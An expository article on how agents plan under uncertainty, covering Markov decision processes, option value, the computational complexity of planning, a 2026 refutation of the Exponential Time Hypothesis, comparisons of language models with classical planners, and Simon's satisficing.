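# Planning and keeping options open: how agents pursue goals in unpredictable environments

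## Goals, states, plans and policies

Planning means working out what to do before doing it. A driver plans with a road map, a chess player with the position on the board, and a warehouse robot with a computer model of the shelves. Each is an agent, which here means anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, and each looks for actions that lead to a desired situation. But things happen that the plan did not allow for: roads close, sensors misread, other people act, and the agent's picture of the world turns out to be wrong. Much of the theory of planning is therefore about how far ahead to compute, when to abandon a plan, and whether to keep several ways to the goal open instead of relying on one. Researchers in operations research, control engineering and computer science share a mathematical model for such problems, which they developed mostly from the 1950s onward.

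### States, actions and goals

A *state* is a description of the situation at one moment that contains everything relevant to what can happen next. The *state space* is the set of all states and the moves between them, and an *action* is what the agent does to make a move. *Acting, Planning, and Learning* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2024), a textbook on automated planning, uses the example of a simple harbour with two robots, three docks and three containers. A state of the harbour specifies where each robot is, what it is carrying and which container sits on which. A robot can take a container only if it is at the right dock and carrying nothing, and the container is on top of its pile. Even an example this small can have hundreds or thousands of states. The number grows with the size of the problem, which is a large part of why computing the best route is often infeasible.

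The simplest way to write down a goal is as a set of states. If the goal is "container 1 at dock 3", the set contains every arrangement of the harbour with container 1 at dock 3, and the agent succeeds by reaching any of them. But a set only distinguishes success from failure. To express that arriving early is better than arriving late, or that fuel use also matters, modellers use a *reward*, a number $R(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$. The agent tries to accumulate as much reward as it can.

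Actions do not always have their intended effects. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) describes an office robot that sometimes stays put when it should move and sometimes overshoots a turn. The *transition probability* $T(s,a,s')$ is the chance that action $a$, taken in state $s$, leads to state $s'$. It depends only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. Modellers can often make this assumption hold by including more information in the state. For example, if a road turns slippery after two days of rain, the state can include the last two days' weather. States, actions, transition probabilities and rewards together make up a *Markov decision process*.

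### Plans and policies

A *plan* is a sequence of actions fixed in advance. If every action has exactly one outcome, a plan is all an agent needs, because it can work out the whole path before it starts. Ghallab and colleagues give a simple procedure for running a plan. The agent observes the current state and takes the next action from the list. If that action is impossible in the current state, the agent stops and reports failure; otherwise it performs the action and repeats the process. When the list runs out, it reports success. This procedure detects a problem only when the next action is impossible, and unless the programmer adds a test for the goal, it reports success at the end of the list even if the agent hasn't reached the goal.

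A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every situation the agent might be in. Kaelbling and colleagues prefer policies for worlds with chance in them, because a fixed sequence of actions may only rarely run as expected. The robot that overshoots its turn doesn't need a new plan if its policy already includes an action for the corridor it ends up in. However, a full policy is large, because it covers a great many states that the agent will never visit. An agent can avoid some of that excess by computing an action only for its current state, performing it, and then observing where it is before computing the next one.

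Plans remain in use even though few if any real environments have one outcome per action, as Ghallab and colleagues acknowledge. Models that assume a single outcome are much simpler to build, and their errors may be tolerable where they are rare and mild.

A policy also doesn't have to represent the goal. *Goal-Directedness*, a wiki entry on the rationality and AI forum LessWrong, distinguishes agents that represent a desired end state and plan towards it from agents whose learned policy drives the environment to some state without representing that state.

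### Value and the Bellman equation

The *value* of a state under a policy is the total reward that an agent can expect if it starts there and follows the policy. This total depends on how many steps remain. The *planning horizon* is how many steps ahead the agent looks when it chooses an action, and it affects which action is best. Only the immediate reward matters when one step is left, but an agent with fifty steps left may get more in total by accepting a lower reward now to reach a better state.

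The Bellman equation ties the best value at one moment to the best value a step later:

$$V_t(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,V_{t-1}(s')\Big],\qquad V_0(s)=0$$

With $t$ steps left, a planner adds each action's immediate reward to the probability-weighted average value of the states it may lead to, with $t-1$ steps left. The largest of these sums is the value of the current state, and the action that produces it is the best action. Since the right-hand side needs only the values for $t-1$ steps, the planner can solve the last step first and work back to the present, a method known as *backward induction*. At each step it compares single actions, using values it has already computed, and never has to compare whole courses of action.

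The factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma$ below 1, the equation still has a unique solution when the horizon is unlimited, and a single policy that doesn't change over time is best from every starting state. Kaelbling and colleagues interpret the discounted sum as the total reward an agent would expect if the run could end after each step with probability $1-\gamma$. Ghallab and colleagues object that solutions are very sensitive to the choice of $\gamma$, that discounting can make an agent short-sighted, and that outside finance there is seldom a good reason to choose any particular value.

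The dispute mostly disappears when the problem is to reach a goal. If the agent receives a reward of 1 on entering a goal state, stops there, and receives no other reward, then the undiscounted value of a state equals the probability of reaching the goal from it.

### A traveller with two ways to begin

Suppose a traveller wants to reach a city and must choose between two routes. One is a mountain road that leads straight there. It is open with probability 0.6 and allows no return, so a traveller who finds it blocked is stuck. The other goes through a junction town, where three roads lead on to the city. Each is open with probability 0.6, independently of the others, and the traveller sees which are open on reaching the town. The traveller cannot wait for a closed road to reopen.

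Backward induction starts in the town. If at least one road is open, the traveller takes it and arrives, so the value is 1. If all three are closed the value is 0, and the chance of that is $0.4^3 = 0.064$. One step earlier, heading for the town is therefore worth

$$(1-0.4^3)\times 1 + 0.4^3\times 0 = 0.936,$$

while the mountain road is worth 0.6. The traveller should go to the town.

The policy "go to the town, then take any road that is open" succeeds with probability 0.936. The plan "go to the town, then take the north road" succeeds with probability 0.6, no better than the mountain, because the traveller chooses a road before seeing which roads are open. The whole gain of 0.336 comes from choosing after looking. Economists call such a gain *option value*.

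A blocked mountain road is a *dead end*, a state from which the agent can no longer reach the goal. So is the town when all its roads are closed. According to Ghallab and colleagues, planning theorists commonly assume that the state space has no dead ends or that some policy is certain to avoid them. The traveller has no such policy and must choose between a 0.4 risk of a dead end on the mountain road and a 0.064 risk in the town. Maximising the chance of success is then a natural aim, though not the only defensible one. If the mountain road took a day and the way through the town a month, someone might reasonably accept the mountain road's 0.6 chance of success.

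### Four sources of unpredictability

A path that looks good on paper can fail for quite different reasons, and they call for different remedies.

*Chance* is involved when the result of an action varies even though the agent knows the state and the probabilities. Throwing dice is the standard example. Looking beforehand doesn't help, but a policy works well because it specifies a response to each result.

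*Hidden state* is a fact that is already settled but that the agent cannot see. The traveller's roads may be like this, if the snow that blocks them fell last night. Until the traveller arrives, the calculation is the same as for chance. But the traveller could find out about last night's snow by telephoning the town, whereas no call could reveal the result of a dice roll that hasn't happened yet.

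A *wrong model* has incorrect transition probabilities or rewards. The traveller's 0.936 is correct only if the three roads close independently. If one storm closes all of them, the true figure is 0.6, and the agent can't detect the mistake from the calculation. It has to learn from the results of its actions, and *Model uncertainty*, part of a textbook on decision making, describes how an agent must balance exploring with using what it has already learned. Ghallab and colleagues advise against trying to model everything, and would leave rare events such as component failures to separate methods of diagnosis and recovery.

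In a *chaotic* system, the present state fully determines the next one, but tiny differences at the start grow until nearly identical beginnings lead to very different ends. *The ground of optimization* (Flint, 2020) gives the example of a billiard table, where moving one ball a few inches while the balls are bouncing around will probably make them come to rest in quite different places. An agent with a perfect model and perfect measurements could predict the balls' motion, but real measurements carry some error, so a real agent can predict it only for a while.

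Under *partial observability*, the agent sees only part of the state and must act on a probability distribution over the rest, which Kaelbling and colleagues call its *belief state*. They illustrate it with four squares in a row, numbered from west to east. The goal is square 3, and the other three look alike. A move east or west succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise goes the opposite way, and a move into a wall leaves the agent where it was. The agent is equally likely to start in square 1, 2 or 4. It moves east and does not find the goal. It would have found the goal nine times in ten from square 2, so it is unlikely to have started there. Rescaling the remaining probabilities to sum to one gives a 0.1 chance that the agent is now in square 1 and a 0.45 chance each for squares 2 and 4. If it moves east again and still does not find the goal, the probabilities for squares 1, 2 and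 4 become 0.1, 0.164 and 0.736, so the agent is probably at the eastern end.

A correctly computed belief state contains everything useful in the agent's history. A planner can therefore treat beliefs as states and apply the Bellman equation to them, though this takes a great deal of computation. It can then evaluate asking for directions and walking down a corridor in the same way, since either action can change the agent's situation and provide information.

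### Optimizing systems

Flint drops the division between agent and environment that the model has used so far. Flint defines an *optimizing system* as a physical system that tends to evolve towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a larger set, its basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed on the way. Builders on a construction site and their materials together form such a system, because if a wall is removed at night, the builders put up another in the morning. A satellite is not an optimizing system, because a push leaves it in a new orbit with no tendency to return. A capped bottle of water is not one either, because the cap keeps the water in but doesn't bring spilled water back.

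One of Flint's examples is a short program that finds the square root of two by repeatedly adjusting an estimate $x$ to reduce $(x^2-2)^2$. If someone overwrites the estimate halfway through, the program still ends at the right answer. Flint includes every number the computer can represent in the basin. This overstates the basin, because a negative value sends the program to minus the square root of two, and a very large one makes the estimates diverge. Flint does say that, in general, the basins of such systems are limited.

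An agent that follows a plan, a fixed list of actions, may miss its target after one shove, whereas an agent with a good policy forms an optimizing system, under this definition, together with its surroundings. Outside the basin, that agent no longer reaches the target, but a different policy still might, unless the agent is in a dead end, a state from which no policy could reach the target.

The definition includes no actions to compare and no degrees of success, so it describes robust goal-reaching but doesn't help anyone decide what to do next. A LessWrong review of Flint's essay adds that the definition omits learning. Unlike a ball rolling into a valley, an agent can steer many different worlds without knowing beforehand which one it is in. *Defining optimization*, an overview of attempts at such definitions, lists the related difficulty that very simple systems qualify, although nobody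 finds them impressive. Flint answers that optimization comes in degrees. A ball in a valley withstands a push, while a ball accompanied by a capable robot also gets past a barrier. But the robot adds new weaknesses, because one flipped bit in its memory may disable it.

### Selection and control

*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019) instead distinguishes processes by how they arrive at their results. A *selection* process repeatedly generates and scores candidates, and only its final output matters. One example is simulated annealing, an algorithm that finds better solutions by trying one candidate after another. A *control* process can take only one path. A heat-seeking missile uses its sensors to adjust its course, and each adjustment affects which later ones are possible. A thermostat is also a controller, although it doesn't search through any options.

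The traveller does both, selecting among imagined journeys by working backward from the city and then exercising control on the actual journey. Demski likewise describes chess programs as controllers with a search inside. A commenter on Demski's post points out a weakness in this combination. The search takes place within a model, so if the model does not match the world, a system can search for the best plan and still achieve nothing outside the model.

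Demski doesn't formally define selection and control, and admits to being still somewhat confused about them. Slot machines and natural selection are both awkward cases. Pulling a slot machine's lever leaves the machine as it was, which resembles selection, but the player pays for every bad pull, so Demski counts it as control. Natural selection discards variants as a search does, but every generation lives with the results. Demski considers whether selection and control are ways of analysing a process more than kinds of process.

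The distinction also leaves open when to search and when to steer. *On Goal-Models* (2026) suggests that the answer depends on distance from the goal. A chief executive can keep a company on course by constant correction, whereas a high-school student who hopes to become a chief executive must first choose among plans. A commenter objected that the student lives only one career, so even that choice is control in Demski's sense. The objection seems right about the terminology, but the practical point still holds. Someone very far from a goal gets little feedback on whether today's step was a good one, so comparing imagined routes is the better use of effort.

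### Two meanings of "heuristic"

In work on decision making, a *heuristic* is a quick decision rule that an agent uses instead of computing the best action. For example, the rule "Never enter a road you cannot turn back on" would have sent the traveller to the junction town without any arithmetic. Writers on search algorithms use the word for a number that estimates how far a state is from the goal or how promising it is, such as the straight-line distance to the city or a rough score for a chess position. The algorithm uses this number to decide which states to examine first, or to judge positions it has no time to search beyond. A bad estimate may only waste time if the search runs long enough to correct for it, whereas a bad decision rule puts the traveller on the wrong road. It is safer to keep "heuristic" for the rule and to call the number a distance estimate.

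## How hard it is to compute the best route

Backward induction solved the traveller's problem in a few lines because the traveller could end up in only a few situations. Most problems have far more. How hard they are to solve depends a good deal on whether the planner receives a complete list of states and moves or a short description from which it has to work out the states.

### Maps and descriptions

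A road map is a list of junctions and the roads between them, and finding the shortest route on it is one of the easier problems in computing. The standard method, which Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959, works outward from the start. It records the shortest distance found so far to each junction, repeatedly picks the unprocessed junction nearest the start, and checks whether the roads from it give a shorter way to its neighbours. It processes each junction once, so the work grows only slightly faster than the map. A laptop can handle a million junctions in about a second.

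Ghallab and colleagues instead give a description of their harbour. A programmer writes down facts that may be true or false, such as "robot 1 is at dock 2". Each action has *preconditions*, which must hold before the agent can take it, and *effects*, which are the facts it changes. With $n$ yes-or-no facts there can be $2^n$ states. Thirty facts give about a billion states, which a computer examining a million per second would get through in 18 minutes. Fifty facts would take it 36 years. Three hundred facts fit on a few pages and give more states than there are atoms in the observable universe. Dijkstra's method would still find the shortest route, but the graph it has to search can be exponentially larger than the description.

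The best plan can also be extremely long. In the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a player moves $n$ discs between three pegs, one at a time, never placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes $2^n-1$ moves, so each extra disc makes the puzzle's description slightly longer but roughly doubles the length of the solution. With 64 discs, a computer printing a million moves per second would need more than 580,000 years to print the solution, even if it spent no time working out the moves.

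### Classes of difficulty

Theorists classify problems by how the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the length of the input. They mostly study yes-or-no questions, such as "Is there a plan of at most 20 steps?"

- P contains the problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time, which means within a fixed power of the input length, such as $n^3$.
- NP contains the problems whose "yes" answers have short proofs that an algorithm can check in polynomial time.
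- PSPACE contains the problems that some algorithm solves with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.
- EXPTIME contains the problems that some algorithm solves in exponential time, which means 2 to the power of a polynomial.
- An undecidable problem is one that no algorithm answers correctly for every input, even with unlimited time and memory.

P lies inside NP, NP inside PSPACE, and PSPACE inside EXPTIME. A problem is *complete* for a class if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class translates into it efficiently. A polynomial-time algorithm for one NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Theorists have proved that P and EXPTIME differ, so EXPTIME-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm.

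### How hard planning is, under which assumptions

The simplest case is *classical planning*, in which the agent knows the starting state, every action has exactly one outcome, and a list of facts and actions describes the problem. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that determining whether any plan exists in this case is PSPACE-complete, even if no action has more than two preconditions and two effects. The problem becomes polynomial if actions only require facts to be true and only make facts true. Actions then never undo a fact, so the planner can apply every available action until no new facts appear and check whether the goal has been reached. But finding the shortest plan is NP-hard even with this restriction.

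The Tower of Hanoi illustrates why classical planning is probably not in NP. The natural proof that a plan exists is the plan itself, which may be far too long to check. Memory is less of a problem. To find out whether one state can lead to another within $2^n$ steps, an algorithm can try every state as the halfway point and check whether each half takes at most $2^{n-1}$ steps, splitting the halves in the same way. It stores only one halfway point at each of $n$ levels and can reuse that memory for the next attempt. The algorithm is extremely slow, but it needs only polynomial memory.

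*The Complexity of Markov Decision Processes* (Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, 1987) added chance but assumed that the input lists every state and transition probability. If the agent always sees the current state, the problem is P-complete, so an optimal policy can be computed in polynomial time, though using many processors probably won't speed this up much. If the agent observes the state only partially, and the number of steps is finite and no greater than the number of states, the problem is PSPACE-complete. The best action may depend on everything the agent has observed, and with ten possible observations at each of 20 steps there are $10^{20}$ histories. According to Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis, even unlimited computation in advance probably wouldn't let the agent act optimally with polynomial time and memory while it is under way.

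Finding the best policy for an agent that observes nothing is NP-complete, which is probably easier than finding one for an agent that observes something. The blind agent's policy is a fixed sequence of actions, which is short enough to check. The blind agent may still do much worse, even if its best policy is easier to compute.

In 1997, Michael Littman studied planning problems that involve chance and are described by facts and actions instead of a list of states. If the agent sees the whole state, deciding whether some policy can reach the goal with a required probability is EXPTIME-complete, and therefore provably outside P. It is PSPACE-complete if the agent must reach the goal within a polynomial number of steps. Fully observed stochastic planning is in P when the input lists every state, but this is consistent with Littman's result because the list can be exponentially longer than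 the description.

Madani, Hanks and Condon (1999), in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning*, studied planning with no limit on the number of steps, under partial observability or with no observations. They proved that no algorithm can determine, for every such problem, whether some plan succeeds with a probability above a given threshold. Their proof adapts a known result about probabilistic automata, which are machines with finitely many states that change state at random as they read a string of letters. No algorithm can determine, for every such machine, whether some string makes it accept with a probability above a threshold. Treating each letter as an action and each accepting state as a goal turns the string into a plan for an agent that observes nothing. Finitely many states still allow infinitely many probability distributions over them, so a planner that has checked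 every plan of up to a million steps can't be sure that a longer one isn't better.

Even an approximate answer to this question is out of reach in general, because no algorithm can reliably tell problems in which some plan is nearly certain to succeed from problems in which every plan is nearly certain to fail. Discounting makes approximation possible, although Madani and colleagues proved that the exact threshold question remains undecidable. If no reward exceeds $R_{\max}$ in size, everything after step $H$ changes the discounted total by at most $\gamma^H R_{\max}/(1-\gamma)$, so a planner can compute the value to any desired accuracy while ignoring rewards far enough in the future. An agent with a deadline also faces a finite calculation, though possibly an enormous one.

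### The end of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

To conclude from several of these results that planning is slow, we must assume that P is smaller than NP or PSPACE. For sharper estimates, theorists long relied on a stronger assumption about a problem called *3-SAT*. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of $n$ true-or-false variables satisfies every condition in a list. Each condition has at most three parts, such as "$x$ is true or $y$ is false or $z$ is true". In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the assumption, called the *Exponential Time Hypothesis*, that for some constant $\varepsilon>0$, no algorithm solves 3-SAT in $2^{\varepsilon n}$ steps in the worst case.

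The hypothesis is false. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI published a refutation by one of its models, which it announced in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding*. Anthropic released its own refutation within a day. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input, using 14 million tokens (word fragments) of output. Both laboratories formalized their refutations in Lean, a program that checks proofs. The algorithms even count the satisfying assignments, in time

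$$2^{O\left(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n}\right)}.$$

Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) adds that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound, which is still enough to refute the hypothesis, and that the result also refutes a stronger version. Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams, who had publicly doubted the hypothesis, invited colleagues to study the result with them in *Message to the TCS Community on ETH*. Simpler proofs followed within days, and Cook's *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026) reported another a month later.

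A faster 3-SAT algorithm doesn't overturn the planning results. Littman's EXPTIME result and the undecidability proof don't depend on any unproved assumption. Bylander's theorem and those of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis establish translations between problems, which remain valid however fast 3-SAT can be solved. Concluding from these translations that planning has no polynomial-time algorithm requires assuming only that P differs from PSPACE, or from NP for the agent without observations. That assumption is weaker than the Exponential Time Hypothesis, and the new running time is still far from polynomial. As far as anyone knows, even P = NP would not make PSPACE-complete problems solvable in polynomial time.

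P versus NP itself remains open, as Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* explains. In November 2026 the same two laboratories proved that VP and VNP, the algebraic counterparts of P and NP, differ. The proof doesn't settle P versus NP, because a program can determine whether a short enough round trip exists without computing the huge polynomial that encodes every round trip.

*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) provides a way to measure how far the new algorithms are from P = NP. The *power index* of a problem is, roughly, the smallest $\alpha$ for which an algorithm solves inputs of length $L$ in time $2^{L^\alpha}$. Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990 that satisfiability has index 1, and the new algorithms are consistent with that. P = NP would require index 0, but index 0 would not be enough to prove P = NP, since a running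 time of $2^{(\log L)^2}$ also has index 0 and is not polynomial.

The refutation does affect finer estimates. For the shortest round trip through $n$ points in a plane, the Exponential Time Hypothesis implied that no algorithm has a running time of $2^{o(\sqrt n)}$, where the exponent grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$. Brunner and colleagues show that the older conjecture of Stearns and Hunt still rules out $2^{O(n^{1/2-\varepsilon})}$ for every $\varepsilon>0$. Many other lower bounds also become only slightly weaker, though the method cannot distinguish exponents that differ only by a logarithmic factor.

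Planning software is unlikely to get faster as a result. Since the early 1990s, some planners have translated the question "is there a plan of at most $k$ steps?" into a satisfiability problem with one variable for each fact and each action at each step. With 50 facts, 100 actions and 20 steps, the problem has about 3,000 variables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that no algorithm of the new kind beats the best older ones on general 3-SAT below about $2^{6000}$ variables, and a formula of that size would be too long for anyone to write down.

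### Sampling the future

A planner that can't list the states can still sample them. The *sparse sampling* algorithm of Michael Kearns, Yishay Mansour and Andrew Ng, from 1999, needs only a simulator that takes a state and an action and returns a reward and a random next state. From the current state $s$, the planner simulates each action $C$ times. It does the same from every state it reaches, and continues to depth $H$. Then it works back through the resulting tree as in backward induction, with the average over the samples in place of the true expectation:

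$$\hat V_h(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\frac{\gamma}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\hat V_{h-1}(s_i)\Big],\qquad \hat V_0(s)=0,$$

where $s_1,\dots,s_C$ are the sampled next states. The agent performs the action with the highest estimate, observes the result, and runs the whole procedure again.

With $k$ actions, $C$ samples of each, and a horizon of $H$, the deepest level of the tree takes $(kC)^H$ simulated steps. This doesn't depend on the number of states, so a world with $2^{300}$ states takes no more steps than a small one. But the number of steps grows exponentially with the horizon. With 4 actions and 10 samples of each, depth 5 takes $40^5$, or about $10^8$, steps, and depth 10 takes about $10^{16}$. At a million simulated steps per second, depth 5 would take about two minutes and depth 10 about 330 years.

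The discount factor determines how far ahead the planner must look. If $\gamma$ is 0.9 and rewards are steady, it must look 44 steps ahead for the steps it ignores to make up less than 1 per cent of the total discounted reward. Forty samples per step would then mean about $10^{70}$ simulated steps. Ten samples per action may also be too few for an accurate estimate, and the theorem of Kearns and colleagues requires more samples as the permitted error shrinks.

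Kearns and colleagues also proved that, in general, no planner that relies only on the simulator can avoid an exponential number of simulator calls. In a maze with two doors at every step and a prize behind only one of the $2^H$ sequences of doors, no simulated run contains any hint of where the prize is until the planner finds it. This bound counts calls to the simulator, so it doesn't depend on P versus NP either. A planner can do better only if it has more information, such as a distance estimate that marks some doors as more promising.

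### What worst-case results leave open

A worst-case hardness theorem describes the hardest inputs as problems get larger. It doesn't imply that a particular problem is hard, that most problems are hard, or that finding a nearly optimal route takes as much computation as finding the best one.

The travelling salesman problem asks for the shortest round trip through a set of places, and its yes-or-no version, whether a round trip within a given length exists, is NP-complete. For 24,978 places in Sweden, the number of possible round trips has about 99,000 digits. Eurasia Review recounts that Keld Helsgaun found a tour of 855,597 units on 18 March 2003. By June, researchers had proved that no tour could be shorter than 855,528 units, so Helsgaun's was at most 69 units too long, less than a hundredth of one per cent. On 20 May 2004 the lower bound reached 855,597, proving that no shorter tour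 exists. The full computation took the equivalent of about 85 years on a single computer.

A driver who set out in March 2003 would have taken the same route as one who waited 14 months for the proof. A lower bound is useful even when it doesn't quite reach the best known solution, because it limits how much further search could improve on it. By June 2003, the bound was already so close that any better route could have been only slightly shorter.

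Particular kinds of planning problem can also be much easier than planning in general. In *Blocksworld*, a standard test, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks. The arm can always solve the problem by putting every block on the table and then building the required stacks from the bottom up, which takes at most two moves per block. Finding the shortest plan, though, is NP-hard. *Sokoban*, a puzzle about pushing boxes through a warehouse, has no such shortcut. A box pushed into a corner is stuck there, which often makes the puzzle unsolvable. Joseph Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete.

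### Language models and classical planners

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) include both domains in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, which compares language models with three classical planners, LAMA, DecStar and Scorpion Maidu. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition. The Blocksworld tasks had up to 477 blocks. The language models received each task in the formal language that planners use and had no access to other software. The classical planners had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. Any valid plan counted, however long (a *satisficing* standard), and a separate program checked the language models' plans.

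Corrêa and colleagues then replaced every name in the tasks with a random string. This doesn't affect classical planners, which don't use the names' meanings, but it removes clues that a language model could use, such as the word "truck".

| Planner or model | Standard tasks solved, of 360 | Obfuscated tasks solved, of 360 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical) | 234 | 234 |
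| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| DecStar (classical) | 227 | 227 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical) | 204 | 204 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's overall lead of 11 tasks is small, and its results relative to the planners varied widely between domains. In Childsnack, a domain about making and serving sandwiches, it solved 44 of the 45 standard tasks, while Scorpion Maidu solved 23. In Rovers, which involves planetary exploration vehicles, Gemini solved 16 and LAMA solved 34. In Blocksworld, Gemini often used the easy method of unstacking everything first. No planner or model solved more than 22 of the 45 Sokoban tasks.

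Gemini 3.1 Pro may have benefited from similar tasks in its training data even when the domains were obfuscated. Its written reasoning showed that it often recognised four of them, including Sokoban, from their structure alone. But it lost only seven tasks in total in the four domains it never recognised, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

A language model can also leave the search to a classical planner. In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had models translate problems from ordinary language into the formal planning language, pass them to a planner, and repair faulty translations. On its own, GPT-5.4 solved 33 per cent of the problems in a disguised version of Blocksworld and 7 per cent in an obfuscated logistics domain. With the planner, it solved every problem in both. Gemini 3 Flash solved about 97 per cent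 in each domain on its own, and the planner did not improve its results. GPT-5.4's low scores may understate its ability, because another language model graded the answers against a reference solution and could have rejected valid plans that differed from it.

When a classical planner and a language model can both find a plan, the classical planner usually needs much less computing power. Corrêa and colleagues report that the classical planners typically solved tasks within seconds on one processor core, whereas DeepSeek-R1 needs more than 1,000 GiB of graphics-processor memory just to run. Classical planners also have a decisive advantage in finding a shortest plan, because some can guarantee that no shorter one exists.

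## Choosing well with limited time and computation

An agent that settles for any valid plan avoids the work of finding the shortest one. The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon thought people make most of their decisions in a similar way. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* (1955), he described the rational person of economic theory, who gives every possible outcome a value, works out how probable each outcome is under each option, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Simon saw no evidence that people do this, or could do it, when a choice is at all complicated. He proposed a procedure that needs much less information and computation.

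### Settling for good enough

An agent that *satisfices* examines its options one by one and takes the first that meets a standard, called its *aspiration level*. In Simon's example, someone selling a house regards any price of $15,000 or more as satisfactory. The seller would still prefer $25,000 to $16,000, but never gets to choose between those offers if they arrive one at a time and each must be answered before the next.

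Simon also tried the idea on chess. From a position in the middle of a game, the next eight moves by each player can go in about $10^{24}$ ways. A satisficing player looks for a move that seems to lead to a clearly won position, checks the opponent's replies, and tries another move if one of them prevents this. Simon had to examine fewer than 100 lines of play in each of two test positions. The saving in computation is large only if players can recognise a good share of the winning positions as won long before checkmate.

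Simon suggested that an agent's aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find, which keeps the agent from searching forever. An agent can also keep its aspiration level the same and widen the set of options it considers. Simon called agents that tend to do this more persistent.

Simon calculated the best threshold for selling the house. Suppose the seller has three days, gets one offer a day, and each offer is equally likely to be $10,000, $15,000 or $20,000. On the last day the seller must take any offer, and the average is $15,000. On the second day the seller should therefore refuse $10,000, and can expect $16,667 on average. So on the first day the seller should accept only $20,000. This is backward induction again, and the best threshold on each day is the price the seller can expect after refusing. Calculating it requires nearly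 complete information about all later offers, but using a threshold only requires comparing each offer with it. Simon expected a seller without that information to start with a high threshold, watch the offers, and adjust.

### An animal in a maze

A year later, in *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, Simon considered how little an animal could compute and still survive. The animal walks through a maze that keeps branching. Each branch point has $d$ paths leading onward, and a randomly scattered fraction $p$ of the branch points have food. The animal can see $v$ moves ahead. If it sees food, it walks there. Otherwise, it takes any path.

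Each move brings a new row of branch points into view, the ones exactly $v$ moves ahead, and there are $d^v$ of them. The chance that none has food is $(1-p)^{d^v}$, so the chance that a given move brings food into view is

$$1-(1-p)^{d^v}.$$

With food at one branch point in a thousand and ten paths from each, the results are as follows.

| Moves ahead the animal can see | New branch points per move | Chance that a move brings food into view | Chance of seeing no food in ten moves |
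|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.095 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.00005 |

An animal that sees $v$ moves ahead and can go $H$ moves without eating has $H-v$ moves in which to spot food, because it needs the last $v$ to reach it. An animal that sees three moves ahead is very safe with a reserve of 13 moves. To be equally safe, it would need a reserve of 102 moves if it saw only two moves ahead, and 1,001 if it saw only one.

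Branching makes long-range planning take much more computation, but it helps here because any food will do and each extra branch within sight is another place food might be. The chance of seeing food depends roughly on $p\,d^v$, the average number of meals that come into view with each move. If food were ten times rarer, the chance for an animal that sees three moves ahead would fall back to 0.095 per move.

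The animal's success therefore depends as much on the maze as on the animal. On a square grid, where paths rejoin, an animal that sees three steps in every direction gains only seven new squares with each step, instead of a thousand, and has about a 0.007 chance of spotting food. If all the food lay in one distant region, random wandering would work poorly, and a memory or a map would help a great deal. The maze also has no dead ends, so a careless turn is never fatal.

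Simon retold the model as a short story, reprinted in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. A man named Hugo lives in a castle whose doors lock behind him, and spends about three hours a day finding a room with a meal in it. Then he develops a taste for French bread and later for ripe olives, and the search takes longer. If only one table in ten will now do, $p$ in the formula is a tenth of what it was, so raising the aspiration level has the same effect as moving to a maze where food is scarcer.

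Complicated behaviour can also come from a simple agent in a complicated environment. In *The Psychology of Thinking*, Simon describes an ant's winding path across a beach. The ant climbs at an angle here and goes round a pebble there, and the shape of its path depends more on the beach than on any plan.

### What another minute of thought is worth

Satisficing leaves open how much thought a decision deserves. Around 1990, the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald suggested treating a computation as an action with its own costs and benefits. Its benefit is that it may change what the agent goes on to do. Let $Q(a)$ be the agent's present estimate of how well action $a$ will turn out, and $Q_c(a)$ the estimate that it will have after computation $c$. The *value of computation* is

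$$\mathrm{VOC}(c)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a Q_c(a)\Big]-\max_a Q(a)-\mathrm{cost}(c).$$

Suppose a traveller knows that one route takes 5 hours and thinks that another takes either 3 or 9, with equal probability. Without further thought, the traveller takes the first route, since the second averages 6 hours. Adding up the stages in a timetable would take ten minutes and show how long the second route really takes. There is a 50% chance that this would reveal a saving of two hours, so the calculation saves an hour on average, less the ten minutes. If the possible times were 5½ and 6½ hours, the calculation would waste ten minutes, because the traveller would take the first route either way.

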